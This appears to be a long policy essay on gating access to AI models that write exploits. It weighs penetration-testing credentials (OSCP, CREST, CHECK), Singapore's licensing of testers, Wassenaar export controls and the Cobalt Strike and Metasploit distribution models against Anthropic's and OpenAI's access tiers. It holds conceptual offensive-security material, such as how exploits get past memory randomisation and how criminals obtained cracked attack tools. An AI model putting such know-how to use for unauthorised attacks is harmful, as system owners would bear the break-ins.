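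OffSec's *Academic Policy* forbids people to use what they learned for anything illegal or unethical, or to harm anyone. OffSec can revoke all of a violator's certificates and ban them for life in its "sole discretion", a phrase Anthropic also uses about withdrawing access. GIAC, which issues a rival penetration testing certificate, GPEN, warns that it may revoke every certificate a cheat has earned.

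These rules apply well beyond the exam, but OffSec cannot see what its graduates do at work and relies on others to tell it. Detection is imperfect even during the exam, when its staff are watching, and OffSec concedes in *Cheating Attempts and the OSCP* that a cheater will occasionally obtain a certificate.

### CREST and CHECK: accrediting the firm

CREST is an international non-profit, founded in Britain, that accredits security firms and examines individual testers. CREST's *Code of Ethics* (2022) defines a member as a company that has met the relevant requirements, agreed to the code of conduct and paid its fees. Clients can complain about a member, and the *Code of Conduct* (2024) covers competence, clients' interests, responsible reporting and sanctions. All members pay the same fee, which is meant to stop CREST depending on its largest members but is hardest for the smallest to afford.

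CHECK is the British government's scheme for firms that test the security of public bodies and critical infrastructure. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs it. Membership is free, according to The Cyber Scheme's *The CHECK Scheme* (2025), but firms must pay for their testers' professional titles and for a basic security certificate for their own systems. They must also submit two recent test reports and employ at least one qualified team leader. Every tester needs government security clearance.

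CHECK also deals with authorisation, which an exam cannot. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires the firm to agree the scope of every test with the customer, at a meeting that includes both the people responsible for the risk and the technical staff who know where the organisation's systems end. The final report must list the machines or addresses that were in scope. Firms send these reports to NCSC, except those on systems classified SECRET or above, which customers keep and must provide on request.

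NCSC therefore receives a record of what the owner agreed to for each job. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI collects anything comparable. The record arrives after the test, so it can't stop a rogue tester, but firms know that NCSC reads a random sample of these records and could ask customers about them.

NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) describes the scheme's limits. NCSC's background checks cover a firm only at the time they are made, and the guide tells buyers not to treat membership as a guarantee. NCSC may exclude a firm on security grounds, but it shares the results of its quality reviews only with the firm concerned, so customers can't see which firms did badly. It has also not assessed any member's ability to research specialist technology such as industrial control systems. CHECK membership would therefore be weak evidence that a firm belongs in Anthropic's Specialized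 Access tier, which covers tests of power grids.

### The UK Cyber Security Council: registering the person

The UK Cyber Security Council, which holds a royal charter, awards professional titles at four levels, from Associate to Chartered. Applicants for a security testing title above Associate must pass a recognised exam, such as the CREST Registered Tester exam for Practitioner. They must also submit written evidence of their competence and commitment, with a recommendation from their employer. CREST, one of four bodies licensed to assess applicants, says it charges £700 plus VAT.

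Holders must pass a recognised exam every three years to keep the title. The UK Cyber Security Council also wants 75 hours of professional development over the same period, though it was still working out how to run this when CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* described the rules. Its *Standard for Professional Competence and Commitment* (2023) leaves ethics codes and discipline to the licensed bodies.

The titles began as a voluntary scheme. ITPro's *UK government opts against regulation for cyber security standards* reported that ministers had decided against regulation and would watch how many people signed up. NCSC then made the titles compulsory for CHECK. Team leaders who had no title by 31 March 2025 lost their eligibility until they obtained one, and other registered testers had a year longer, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*. An AI company could have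 a similar effect without any change in the law. If it offered the best models only to people with a particular title, most testers would soon need that title.

The Council is currently far too small for that. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records 386 new registrations in the year, up from 231 the year before. The two years' registrations combined equal about 1% of the people who work in the British sector. Public funds helped 306 people with the cost of registering, so demand at full price may be weaker than the growth suggests.

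### What the credentials leave out

A gatekeeper could check a person's identity, skill, authorisation, purpose and conduct over time. The three credentials cover these unevenly:

| | OSCP | CHECK membership | Security testing title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Proctored exam, with a ban on stand-ins | Government clearance for every tester | Named applicant with an employer's recommendation |
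| Skill | One practical exam | Titles for testers, samples of the firm's reports | Exam every three years, evidence of experience |
| Authorisation for the target | None | Scope agreed with each customer | None |
| Purpose | Promise not to misuse the training | Work for public bodies and critical infrastructure | Code of ethics |
| Conduct over time | OffSec can act if it learns of misuse | NCSC samples reports and can exclude firms | Licensed bodies apply discipline |

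CHECK does best of the three because it monitors the penetration tests themselves, while CREST and OSCP mostly assess the people who carry them out. It can do this because its customers are a limited group of mostly public bodies that have to cooperate with NCSC. A scheme for every private company that buys a penetration test would need many more staff, and many of those companies would object to sending a government agency a list of their weaknesses.

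A thief can pass the OSCP exam and sign OffSec's policy, but the policy still gives testers with careers to protect a reason to comply. CREST likewise tells candidates that passing its exams demonstrates only technical competence and that NCSC decides who joins CHECK.

Lacking a credential is even weaker evidence about a person. The bounty hunter who suspects a flaw in a retailer's web server may have found dozens of real flaws without taking an exam. A freelancer has no employer to recommend them for a British title. A tester who can't get British clearance can't work on CHECK tests.

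Exam prices probably also skew certificates towards rich countries. A London consultancy can afford $1,699 for an employee's exam, but for a self-taught researcher in Nigeria or Bangladesh that may be several months' income. According to its price list, OffSec offers payment in instalments only to people in the United States. For an open-source maintainer the price hardly matters, because an exam in breaking into company networks has little to do with whether that person can be trusted to repair a web server. The maintainer's public record of patches is better evidence.

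### The leaked CREST exams

In August 2020 someone posted hundreds of files to GitHub and Dropbox. Some carried the name of NCC Group, a large British testing firm and CREST member. The files included notes on CREST exams and multiple-choice questions with answers. One was billed as a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*.

The Register's *CREST* (2020) reported that CREST told members it had already retired the leaked material between June 2018 and July 2020. CREST also updated its exams and appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, and NCSC assisted. The chair of CREST's British branch, who was a director at NCC Group, took no part in the inquiry.

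Muncaster (2021) reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that, a year later, the investigator had interviewed 22 people and found 25 files of concern among about 400. CREST concluded that NCC Group staff and candidates had twice broken its code and their confidentiality agreements between 2012 and 2014. An employee had improperly discussed the exams, and someone else had made notes based on them. CREST held the firm "vicariously responsible" as their employer, but found no evidence that it had known of or approved their actions.

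CREST also found no sign that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. This is the least convincing of the published findings, because one file offered a copy of an exam to help people pass it. The finding may still be right, since the copy might have been inaccurate or unused. Outsiders cannot judge because CREST refused to publish the investigator's full report. The Register's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) quotes CREST's explanation that witnesses had spoken in confidence. That justifies removing names, but CREST could have published its reasoning about unfair advantage without them.

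CREST required NCC Group to improve its security and processes but did not expel it. In a statement published the same week, NCC Group (2021) accepted this and said the misconduct had not continued after 2014. CREST promised to rewrite its confidentiality agreements, according to The Register's *Slap on wrist for NCC Group over CREST exam-cheating scandal* (2021). It also promised members clearer guidance on training and began asking them for declarations about their training material. PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* (2021) reported that nobody had established who posted the files.

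Ian Glover, then CREST's president, called the response "entirely proportionate" and stressed the investigator's independence. But the panel that considered the investigator's report and made recommendations was made up of NCC Group's industry peers, elected by CREST's members. Peers understand the work, but they also compete with the firm they are judging or may one day face the same panel. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry lacked accountability for individuals, firms and certification bodies, whereas other professions can stop people from practising.

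An expelled CREST member can usually carry on testing, because the law in Britain and the United States requires the owner's permission, not CREST membership. If AI companies granted access based on membership, an expelled firm would also lose its best tools. Expulsion would then be a serious penalty, and CREST would need much more open procedures than it used in 2021. It would also need to work faster, because a year is a long time to investigate notes from an old exam and far too long to let a suspected thief keep using a model that writes exploits.

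### Evidence for Anthropic, but not a decision

For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts evidence such as a firm's CREST or CHECK accreditation and its testers' OSCP, GPEN or CREST Registered Tester certificates. It prefers proof that it can look up in a public register or certification directory, and then decides for itself whether to grant access.

This resembles CHECK, where professional bodies test skill and NCSC decides which firms to admit. The division is reasonable in both cases, since neither NCSC nor an AI company needs to write its own skills exam. But Anthropic sells a security product that competes with some applicants' products, while NCSC doesn't sell penetration tests, so Anthropic has more reason to explain a refusal.

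Credentials do little to help individual researchers under these rules. These researchers need no certificate for Defense Access, which is good for self-taught people. But a lone tester cannot apply for Red Team Access, even with an OSCP, which requires passing an exam in the kind of work Red Team Access permits.

Certificates can be expensive for the two-person testing firm. If both testers need one, the exams alone cost $3,398 at OffSec's current price, without training. Anthropic's rules name OSCP and not OSCP+, so a tester who passed ten years ago and has done no testing since would appear to satisfy that condition. Asking for a recent exam or recent work would be a better test, and recent work would usually be cheaper to prove.

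CREST's new accreditation for firms that use AI in penetration testing is more relevant than either. It opened on 28 July 2026, with requirements on governance, human oversight and openness with clients. Simpson (2026), announcing it for CREST, cited research in which 69% of penetration testing providers already used AI and 85% expected clients to demand more transparency about it. More than 50 members had started the process. The first ten firms to join are mostly small or specialist, such as JUMPSEC and Packetlabs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

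An assessor who has examined how a firm supervises its AI tools knows something that Anthropic can't learn from an OSCP certificate. But the accreditation is too new to have a track record, and CREST designed it to reassure firms' clients. CREST's AI pages describe a programme that sets standards for how firms use and test AI, not for who should receive restricted models. In March, Simpson (2026) wrote only that coordination between technology providers, service providers, buyers and regulators was becoming more important.

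### If the bodies decided

Handing the decision to such bodies would take it away from the companies that sell the models. A firm that Anthropic might see as a competitor could apply to CREST instead, and one approval could cover both Anthropic and OpenAI. But there would still be conflicts of interest. CREST's executive comes from its member firms, which compete with many applicants, and both CREST and OffSec earn money from exams that more people would then have to take. The Council has no testing business to protect, but most of its income comes from a shrinking government grant, and its trustees report "a material uncertainty" about its future if commercial income fails to grow.

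Capacity would also be a problem. OpenAI was expanding its scheme to thousands of individuals within three months of launch, while the Council, with about 13 staff, registered 386 people in a year. Its licensed bodies do much of the assessing and could hire more assessors, but applicants would probably wait longer and pay more. Bounty hunters and maintainers would fare worst if the bodies applied their current rules, which suit people with employers and clients.

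The bodies also cannot see what anyone does with a model. If a tester with CREST approval began probing strangers' servers, the developer could see it in its logs long before a client complained. The developer would have to keep the power to suspend accounts immediately. It could then report the case to CREST, which could decide whether to withdraw the credential. CREST would need to hear the tester's side before deciding, because safety classifiers make mistakes and a false alarm could end a career.

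Anthropic is unlikely to give up its veto while it is blamed for what its models do. But it could limit its use of the veto by agreeing to admit any firm that has current CREST or CHECK accreditation and meets its security conditions, unless it gives the firm a specific written reason for refusing. The firm could then take that reason to its accrediting body and contest it, which today's rules give it no way to do.

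## Singapore and the Wassenaar Arrangement: licences for testers and for tools

In Britain, a tester can keep working after CREST expels them. Singapore requires people and firms that sell penetration tests to hold a licence, and anyone who sells them without one risks up to two years in prison. Other governments have tried to license the tools instead, through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to place under export control. Both sets of rules predate AI models that can write exploits.

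### Who needs a licence in Singapore

Singapore's parliament passed the *Cybersecurity Act 2018* in February 2018, but the licensing part took effect only on 11 April 2022, after further study and consultation. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) runs the scheme, which requires a licence for two services, penetration testing and monitoring a client's systems for attacks. According to CSA's *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022), the agency started with these two because they are widely used and give an outsider deep access to a client's systems.

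The Act defines penetration testing as searching for vulnerabilities in a system's defences and compromising those defences. A consultant who scans a client's web server and reports that it seems to lack a check therefore needs no licence, but one who proves it by fetching the password file needs one. Red teams need a licence if their work includes penetration testing. Anthropic draws a roughly similar line between its two lower tiers by requiring Red Team Access for exploit development.

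The licence requirement applies to companies, freelancers, subcontractors and resellers, including foreign ones that sell to customers in Singapore. Each company in a corporate group needs its own licence. Employees of a licensed firm don't need one, and neither do people who work unpaid or companies that test only their own group's systems.

A bank's red team can therefore attack the bank's own systems without a licence, while a two-person testing firm must apply for one before it advertises. It is less clear whether bug bounty hunters need a licence. They are paid to test other people's systems, but the Act covers only people who are in the business of doing so. A student who earns one bounty a year probably doesn't need a licence, but a full-time hunter might. CSA does not discuss bug bounties in either of the notes it published after consulting the industry.

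### A test of character

Applicants must be "fit and proper". The licensing officer may consider convictions for fraud or dishonesty, civil judgments, bankruptcy, mental disorder and any licence the officer has revoked before. The officer may also refuse a licence if granting it would be against the public interest or could threaten national security. A conviction doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant, and CSA told worried respondents that a properly managed mental health condition wouldn't either.

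For a business, the test applies to its directors and managers. Foreign directors must also obtain a certificate from their home country showing that they have no criminal record there, according to the *FAQs* (2022) of CSRO, CSA's licensing office. OpenAI's identity check can't establish whether someone has a criminal record. However, the state doesn't individually check the employees who carry out the security tests, so a thief could still do this work if the employer's directors and managers pass.

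The test is a weak measure of skill. A firm must show that one of its managers or supervisors has a relevant qualification or experience, but nobody has to pass an exam. Singapore set no quality requirements when it started the scheme, which it called light-touch. CSRO advises buyers to check whether a licensed firm has CREST accreditation and whether its testers hold professional certificates, so it leaves the judgement of skill largely to the profession.

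This kept the licence cheap. At launch, CSA (2022) set the fee for a two-year licence at S$500 for individuals and S$1,000 for businesses, so a business paid less than half the price of one OSCP exam. Processing took up to about eight weeks, which might be tolerable for a firm planning its year but would be too slow for someone who needed access during a break-in.

By August 2026, 320 businesses held the monitoring licence, and probably more held the one for penetration testing. The monitoring licensees included the Singapore arm of Kaspersky, the Russian security company whose software the US Commerce Department banned from sale in 2024. Governments can disagree about whether a company is trustworthy, so an AI developer that accepted any country's licence would be relying on that country's judgement of the applicants.

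### The 2026 changes

CSA tightened one requirement and relaxed another in February 2026. Under CSA's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026), licensees have until 31 December to obtain either certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 or the third of five levels of the Cyber Trust mark, a Singaporean certificate for a firm's own security. Certification should make it harder for an intruder to steal clients' secrets from a testing firm, but it doesn't show whether the firm is good at testing.

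Small firms and freelancers complained about the paperwork and proposed a simpler way to prove their systems were secure. CSA agreed to study the idea but kept the deadline. In late August, only 75 of the 320 monitoring businesses appeared on the public register with the required certificate or better. Some of the others may have been waiting for an assessor, and the low number suggests small firms had reason to worry about bottlenecks.

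The relaxed requirement is renewal, which is now due every five years instead of every two. In 2022 CSA resisted calls for a longer term, saying that renewals let it check whether licensees were still fit to hold one. Licensees must now report relevant convictions within 30 days, but a dishonest licensee has an obvious reason not to. Anthropic and OpenAI can notice a change in behaviour much sooner because they see what their users ask for.

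### Records, penalties and appeals

For each job, a licensee must record the client's name and address, who did the work, the date and the type of service, and keep the record for at least three years. CSA may demand these records, and since October 2025 its officers may also enter a licensee's office to inspect them. After a theft, investigators can use the records to check who did work for the client.

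The Act's list does not include proof that the client owned the server, or the limits the client set. Firms may keep their contracts as records, and a good contract would contain both. But Britain's CHECK scheme handles authorisation better, because it requires a record of the agreed scope. Singapore's licence conditions require firms to obey the Computer Misuse Act, so a firm that breaks into a stranger's server can lose its licence and be prosecuted.

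Anyone who sells a licensable service without a licence can be fined up to S$50,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. They also cannot sue a client who refuses to pay. This second penalty works without a prosecutor, although a tester who takes payment in advance can avoid it. The client commits no offence by hiring an unlicensed tester.

CSA can fine a licensee up to S$10,000 for each breach of licence conditions, to a maximum of S$50,000, or suspend or revoke the licence. The officer must first notify the licensee and allow time to respond, at least 21 days for a fine and generally 14 for a suspension or revocation. Licensees and refused applicants can appeal to the minister. Under the *Cybersecurity Act 2018*, an ordinary revocation seems not to take effect while an appeal is pending, but the officer can make one effective immediately in the public interest.

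These protections are much stronger than those in the AI companies' schemes, neither of which offers an outside appeal. Still, the minister, whose decision on an appeal is final, is not an independent judge, because the minister may also direct the licensing officer on how to run the scheme.

### Has licensing made anyone safer?

CSA wants its changes to raise basic security standards across the country, but neither of its closing notes gives figures for the quality of tests, their price, or crimes by testers before and after licensing began. The scheme is good evidence that a state can license several hundred firms without shutting down the trade, but not yet that clients get better tests or suffer fewer break-ins.

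Research on other occupations gives some reason for caution about licensing. A 2015 Obama White House review found higher prices under stricter licensing in nine of eleven studies, while most research found no improvement in quality. Many of those occupations require long training, whereas Singapore mainly requires a clean record and a fee, so its licensing may well affect prices less. The certificate required from 2026 could change that for freelancers, who must spread its cost over fewer jobs.

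The best argument for licensing is that clients often can't tell a careful tester from a careless or dishonest one. With a public register, they at least know that somebody has checked the firm's directors, and a convicted fraudster can't simply start again under a new company name. The main argument against licensing is that criminals don't apply for licences. A thief in another country has no Singaporean clients, can attack a server in Singapore without a licence, and is already breaking a more serious law by doing so.

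Malaysia and Ghana have passed similar laws. Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024 requires licences for the same two services as Singapore's, but the maximum penalty for working without a licence is RM500,000 and ten years in prison. Ghana's Cyber Security Authority began licensing firms in 2023 under a 2020 act. It covers more services, including digital forensics, and also accredits individual professionals, so it can assess employees, which Singapore leaves to employers. The wider coverage could slow down a Ghanaian company that needs a foreign specialist during an attack.

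A tester who works in all three countries may need three approvals, none of which shows whether a client in France has agreed to a test. An AI developer could reasonably accept any of them as evidence of identity and character, but it would need another way to assess the many honest testers who live in countries without such a licence.

### How export controls caught the wrong people

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled technologies. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The members have no joint enforcement body, so each government writes the agreed controls into its own law and decides which exports to license.

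The Wassenaar Arrangement defines intrusion software as software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protective countermeasures, and that also either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls cover software for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software. They do not cover intrusion software itself, so a traveller whose laptop carries a virus does not breach them.

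The script that fetches a password file from the faulty web server would probably fall outside this definition, because the server fails to refuse the request and the script defeats no countermeasure. But suppose the server also has a memory error. Modern operating systems shuffle the locations of a program's data in memory so that an attacker can't predict where to send malicious instructions. An exploit that gets round the shuffling and runs those instructions fits the definition of intrusion software, whether a spy or a researcher wrote it.

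The US Commerce Department's draft rule, published in May 2015, would have required a licence to export the controlled items to any country except Canada. An American who found the memory error could have told a maintainer in Germany that it existed, but might have needed a licence to explain how to get past the protection. The maintainer needs that explanation to judge how serious the flaw is and whether a patch stops the attack. Explaining it to a German colleague in the same American office could also have counted as an export.

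The American could have posted the whole explanation on a public website without a licence, because US export rules do not control published information. The rule would therefore have hindered a private warning to the one person able to fix the flaw, while allowing a public post that any thief could read.

The department also proposed a general policy of refusing licences for products that included exploits for unknown flaws. Security companies, which trade such information across borders every day, sent hundreds of objections. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Later that year, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulty of taking the results out of Japan. Researchers demonstrate new exploits at the contest so that manufacturers can repair the flaws.

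The department never put the draft into force. American negotiators, helped by security experts including Katie Moussouris, went back to the other members and obtained a narrower text in December 2017. It exempts technical knowledge exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The American can now send the full explanation to the German maintainer, and a company under attack can send an exploit's details to foreign specialists helping it recover.

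The exemptions protect an activity regardless of who carries it out. A self-taught bounty hunter who reports a flaw to the maintainer benefits as much as a bank with a certified red team, and no official has to decide which of them is a professional. This is a better model than Britain's planned defence for researchers, which would depend on a professional title. It works because the recipient's role is usually easy to establish, since maintainers can prove that they maintain the server. An AI developer would find the model harder to apply to a request to write an exploit, because the person asking may not yet have told anybody about the flaw.

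### The American rule and the limits of export law

The United States issued its version of the Wassenaar controls in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. A broad exception lets companies export most controlled cyber tools without applying for a licence. The exception excludes embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. It also restricts exports to government users in a longer list of countries and to many private users in China and Russia, with allowances for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

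An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a system without authorisation. This is the right test, but the government leaves the exporter to apply it. A company selling an attack tool to a Brazilian testing firm must look for signs of misuse, much as Anthropic does when the same firm asks to use a model. Unlike Anthropic, the exporter works under a public rule and faces legal penalties if it ignores what it knows.

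Export controls can affect companies that have an office and a business they could lose. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments, so the company needed separate approval for sales outside the European Union. But Italy had granted that licence only the year before. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its control lists, approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which governments used against journalists. A licence requirement lets officials refuse a sale, but some will approve it for diplomatic or commercial reasons.

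The controls do even less about criminals who write their own tools or copy someone else's. They also change slowly, because the members amend the list by consensus and then revise their national laws. OpenAI rewrote its access rules several times in 2026. Some of those changes were badly handled, but a rule that took eight years to become workable would have helped little in deciding who should get GPT-6 Cyber in November.

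### Does either law cover a hosted model?

A retailer in Singapore that asks GPT-6 Cyber to attack its own web server needs no licence, because it isn't selling the test to anyone else. A testing firm that uses the model for a paying client does need one, just as it would if its staff did everything by hand.

OpenAI's position is harder to settle. Singapore Statutes Online's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018) defines a cybersecurity service as paid work intended mainly to protect another person's computer. A company does not provide such a service merely by selling security programs that users install without its help. That exception would not help OpenAI, because the model runs on OpenAI's computers and the retailer installs nothing. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI takes money to find flaws in the retailer's defences and compromise them, which is how the Act defines penetration testing.

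OpenAI could reply that it only rents out a tool and that the retailer does the testing. This seems the more natural reading when an employee directs each step, but it is less convincing when the retailer types one instruction and an AI agent plans and carries out the whole attack. The argument also depends on the model, because a general model that people use mostly for letters and spreadsheets is not intended mainly for security. CSA did not address the question in 2026, though it clarified that its proposed data-protection certificate was not aimed at cloud providers.

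Even if OpenAI needed a licence, CSA would assess OpenAI and its directors, not its customers. A thief who used the model to attack someone else's server would break Singapore's hacking law but would not need a testing licence, so OpenAI would still decide whom to admit.

Export law also fits hosted models badly. The intrusion-software controls could apply if a developer sent a bank abroad a model specially designed to write exploits, for the bank to run on its own machines. Under the Commerce Department's long-standing view of cloud software, using a hosted model remotely would not be an export. But if the model explains to a user in Brazil how to defeat the web server's memory protection, the developer may have exported the same knowledge that the American researcher wanted to email to Germany.

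That export would be exempt if the user were a maintainer repairing the flaw, and the American exception would probably cover many other users. But the developer would have to know who the user was and what they intended, which it can't learn from a request alone. The intrusion-software rules include no guidance on which customers a developer should trust. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on other export powers when he restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

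## Cobalt Strike and Metasploit: a vetted attack tool and an open one

Export rules mostly leave the seller of an attack tool to judge its own customers. Fortra, an American software company, judges who can buy Cobalt Strike, a program that red teams use to imitate a skilled intruder. Criminals use it too, along with Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits and the tools to run them. Rapid7, another security company, lets anyone download Metasploit.

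The two programs overlap, but their strengths differ. With Metasploit, a tester picks an exploit for a known flaw and tries it against a server. Cobalt Strike is most useful once the tester is inside the client's network. The tester installs a small program called Beacon on a computer there and sends it commands from their own server. The red team can then find out how far an intruder could spread before the staff noticed.

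### How Fortra screens its buyers

Fortra writes that Cobalt Strike "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates", so the company tries to sell it only to professionals. Fortra examines every order and trial request for signs of deception, and checks the foreign ones against US sanctions lists. It also considers where applicants are and whether they have a plausible use for the program. Only approved applicants can download a copy, and they must agree to use it ethically. Fortra reports every foreign sale and trial to the US government.

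Two technical measures back up the screening. The trial version is worse at evading defences, and the licensed version adds a customer identifier to the files it generates. If investigators find such a file after a break-in, they may be able to tell whose copy produced it.

These checks resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI ask of applicants and have the same gap. Fortra doesn't describe checking whether each target's owner has agreed to the test.

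Price also limits who can buy these tools. MDSec, which sells a rival tool called Nighthawk, says the tool's price and minimum order leave mostly "serious and established red teams" as possible buyers. That makes vetting easier for MDSec, but it also excludes many two-person testing firms, even honest ones.

Screening can also exclude defenders. A comment in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) criticised Cobalt Strike's previous owner for restricting cybersecurity vendors' purchases of the tool, which their products have to detect when criminals use it. The owner may have worried that vendors would learn to block it, making it less useful to red teams. But it is hard to justify keeping the tool from defenders once criminals have copies.

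### How criminals got it anyway

Criminals stole older versions and cracked them, altering them to work without a valid licence. A 2019 blog post, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, noted that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running obviously cracked copies, although the seller verified its buyers. Britain's National Crime Agency dates the problem to the mid-2010s. The program comes with training guides and videos, so a criminal with a pirated copy needed little skill or money to use it.

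At least one gang reportedly spent $30,000 on legitimate Cobalt Strike licences and passed them on to other groups, according to Propelex, which cites a 2021 investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs. The makers of Cobalt Strike (2021) accepted that people would "inevitably" misappropriate the program from time to time.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) connects cracked copies of Cobalt Strike with attacks on the Costa Rican government and Ireland's health service. It also links the ransomware families that relied on these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. That figure counts all the attacks by those families, so it doesn't show that Cobalt Strike was essential to each one. Microsoft also saw groups acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies.

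On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share information about threats, to disrupt the criminals' servers. They could notify the internet providers hosting the servers, which would then help take the servers offline. The claims included copyright infringement, because the criminals had copied and altered the companies' code.

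The police followed in the last week of June 2024 with an operation called Morpheus, led by the National Crime Agency. They targeted 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. The operation took more than two and a half years of work. A criminal whose server is taken down also still has a copy of the program and can install it somewhere else.

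### Did the crackdown work?

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 web domains. The average time between spotting a server and taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

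Other counts don't fully match this. The security company Recorded Future searches the internet for the control servers that attack tools report to. Its *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found that detections of Cobalt Strike servers rose by 65% in a year that included the police operation. Its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reported only a "slight decline" the following year.

Recorded Future's count includes servers run by honest testers, and the company kept getting better at finding servers of every kind, so the count could have risen even as criminal use fell. But if Fortra's 80% figure is also right, licensed use or detection must have grown a great deal.

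Like Fortra, Google's incident response firm Mandiant reports a decline. Its *M-Trends 2026* reports that Beacon appeared in 28% of investigations in 2021, 15% in 2022, 10% in 2023, 5% in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Half of that decline had happened by the end of 2022, before the court order, so the crackdown can't explain all of it.

Attackers had other tools to move to. Recorded Future found that the use of Sliver, which is free, and Brute Ratel, a commercial tool that had leaked, rose sharply in 2024, and thought the attention on Cobalt Strike had probably contributed. In 2025 Mandiant found the backdoor from another free tool, AdaptixC2, in 5% of the ransomware-related intrusions it investigated. Most likely, legal action made cracked copies of Cobalt Strike less convenient and some criminals switched.

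### The case for giving it away

H. D. Moore, an American security researcher, started Metasploit in 2003, and Rapid7 bought the project in 2009. The company sells a version with more automation and support, but the basic program is free, and its licence lets anyone copy and change it.

The argument for a public attack tool is that defenders need to test their systems against what attackers already have. Suppose attackers have begun to exploit a flaw that makes a web server give out files from outside its public folder. A hospital's only IT worker can install the patch, then test it by using a public exploit to try to fetch the password file. The worker can also see whether the attempt sets off the hospital's alarms. Publishing the exploit gives the attackers little, because they already have one.

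Supporters add that public tools train newcomers and keep testers up to date, as Litvak (2020) explains in *VB2020*. Opponents reply that free tools save attackers the work of writing their own. Both can be true of the same program, so the important comparison is between how many attackers and how many defenders lacked the capability before somebody published it.

Metasploit grew out of a tradition called full disclosure. In the 1990s, researchers on public mailing lists began publishing everything they knew about a software flaw, often including a working exploit, without waiting for a patch. Many had found that companies ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them. Publishing the details warned users and embarrassed companies into acting, but it also gave attackers the same information before a patch existed.

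Coordinated disclosure keeps the pressure on the maintainer and reduces that harm. The researcher privately tells the maintainer about the flaw and sets a deadline, normally 90 days at Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws. The researcher publishes the details once a patch exists, or at the deadline if the maintainer has done nothing. Nobody has to decide which members of the public deserve to know. The maintainer hears first because only the maintainer can repair the official version.

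The delay helps less when attackers find the flaw themselves. Mandiant's average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released. The average excludes the many flaws that attackers never exploit.

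Patches don't end the danger either. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, before SAP patched it in April 2025, and Mandiant tracked six more that did so afterwards. A public exploit would have made no difference to the first four but could have helped the other six, although Mandiant doesn't report how they got their exploits. The hospital also most needs a way to check its patch during this later period.

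### How many attackers use public tools

Litvak, then a researcher at the security company Intezer, complained in 2020 that "very little evidence" existed for either side. He drew on malware samples and published reports to map which groups used which free tools. To find connections the reports had missed, he compiled dozens of open-source attack libraries in many ways and searched Intezer's malware database for the resulting code patterns. The project covered 129 tools, whose users ranged from low-level gangs to state-sponsored groups, according to Information Security Buzz (2020).

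The map shows that the practice was widespread, but not how many break-ins depended on it. Litvak also found that public code helps defenders because it is easier to recognise. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reported that Intezer used one open-source library as a clue to find samples from the North Korean group Lazarus that security products had almost entirely missed.

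*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) provides more recent data. It analyses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which records 66 of its 152 groups (43%) as obtaining ready-made tools. The paper gives 8.2% because it divides by 807 groups, most of which come from a second catalogue that doesn't record techniques. The 43% figure is more informative, though it describes well-known groups that security companies have studied closely. It may also be too low, because MITRE ATT&CK leaves out some of what its source reports contain. The figure doesn't separate groups that downloaded a free tool from those that stole a commercial one.

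In 2020 Recorded Future found 1,441 control servers for Cobalt Strike and 1,122 for Metasploit, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. By 2025 Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the servers Recorded Future linked to offensive security tools, and Metasploit for just over 10%. Even allowing for the honest testers in both totals, the vetted program was much more common than the free one. Attackers seem to choose a tool largely for how well it works, and to go to some trouble to get it.

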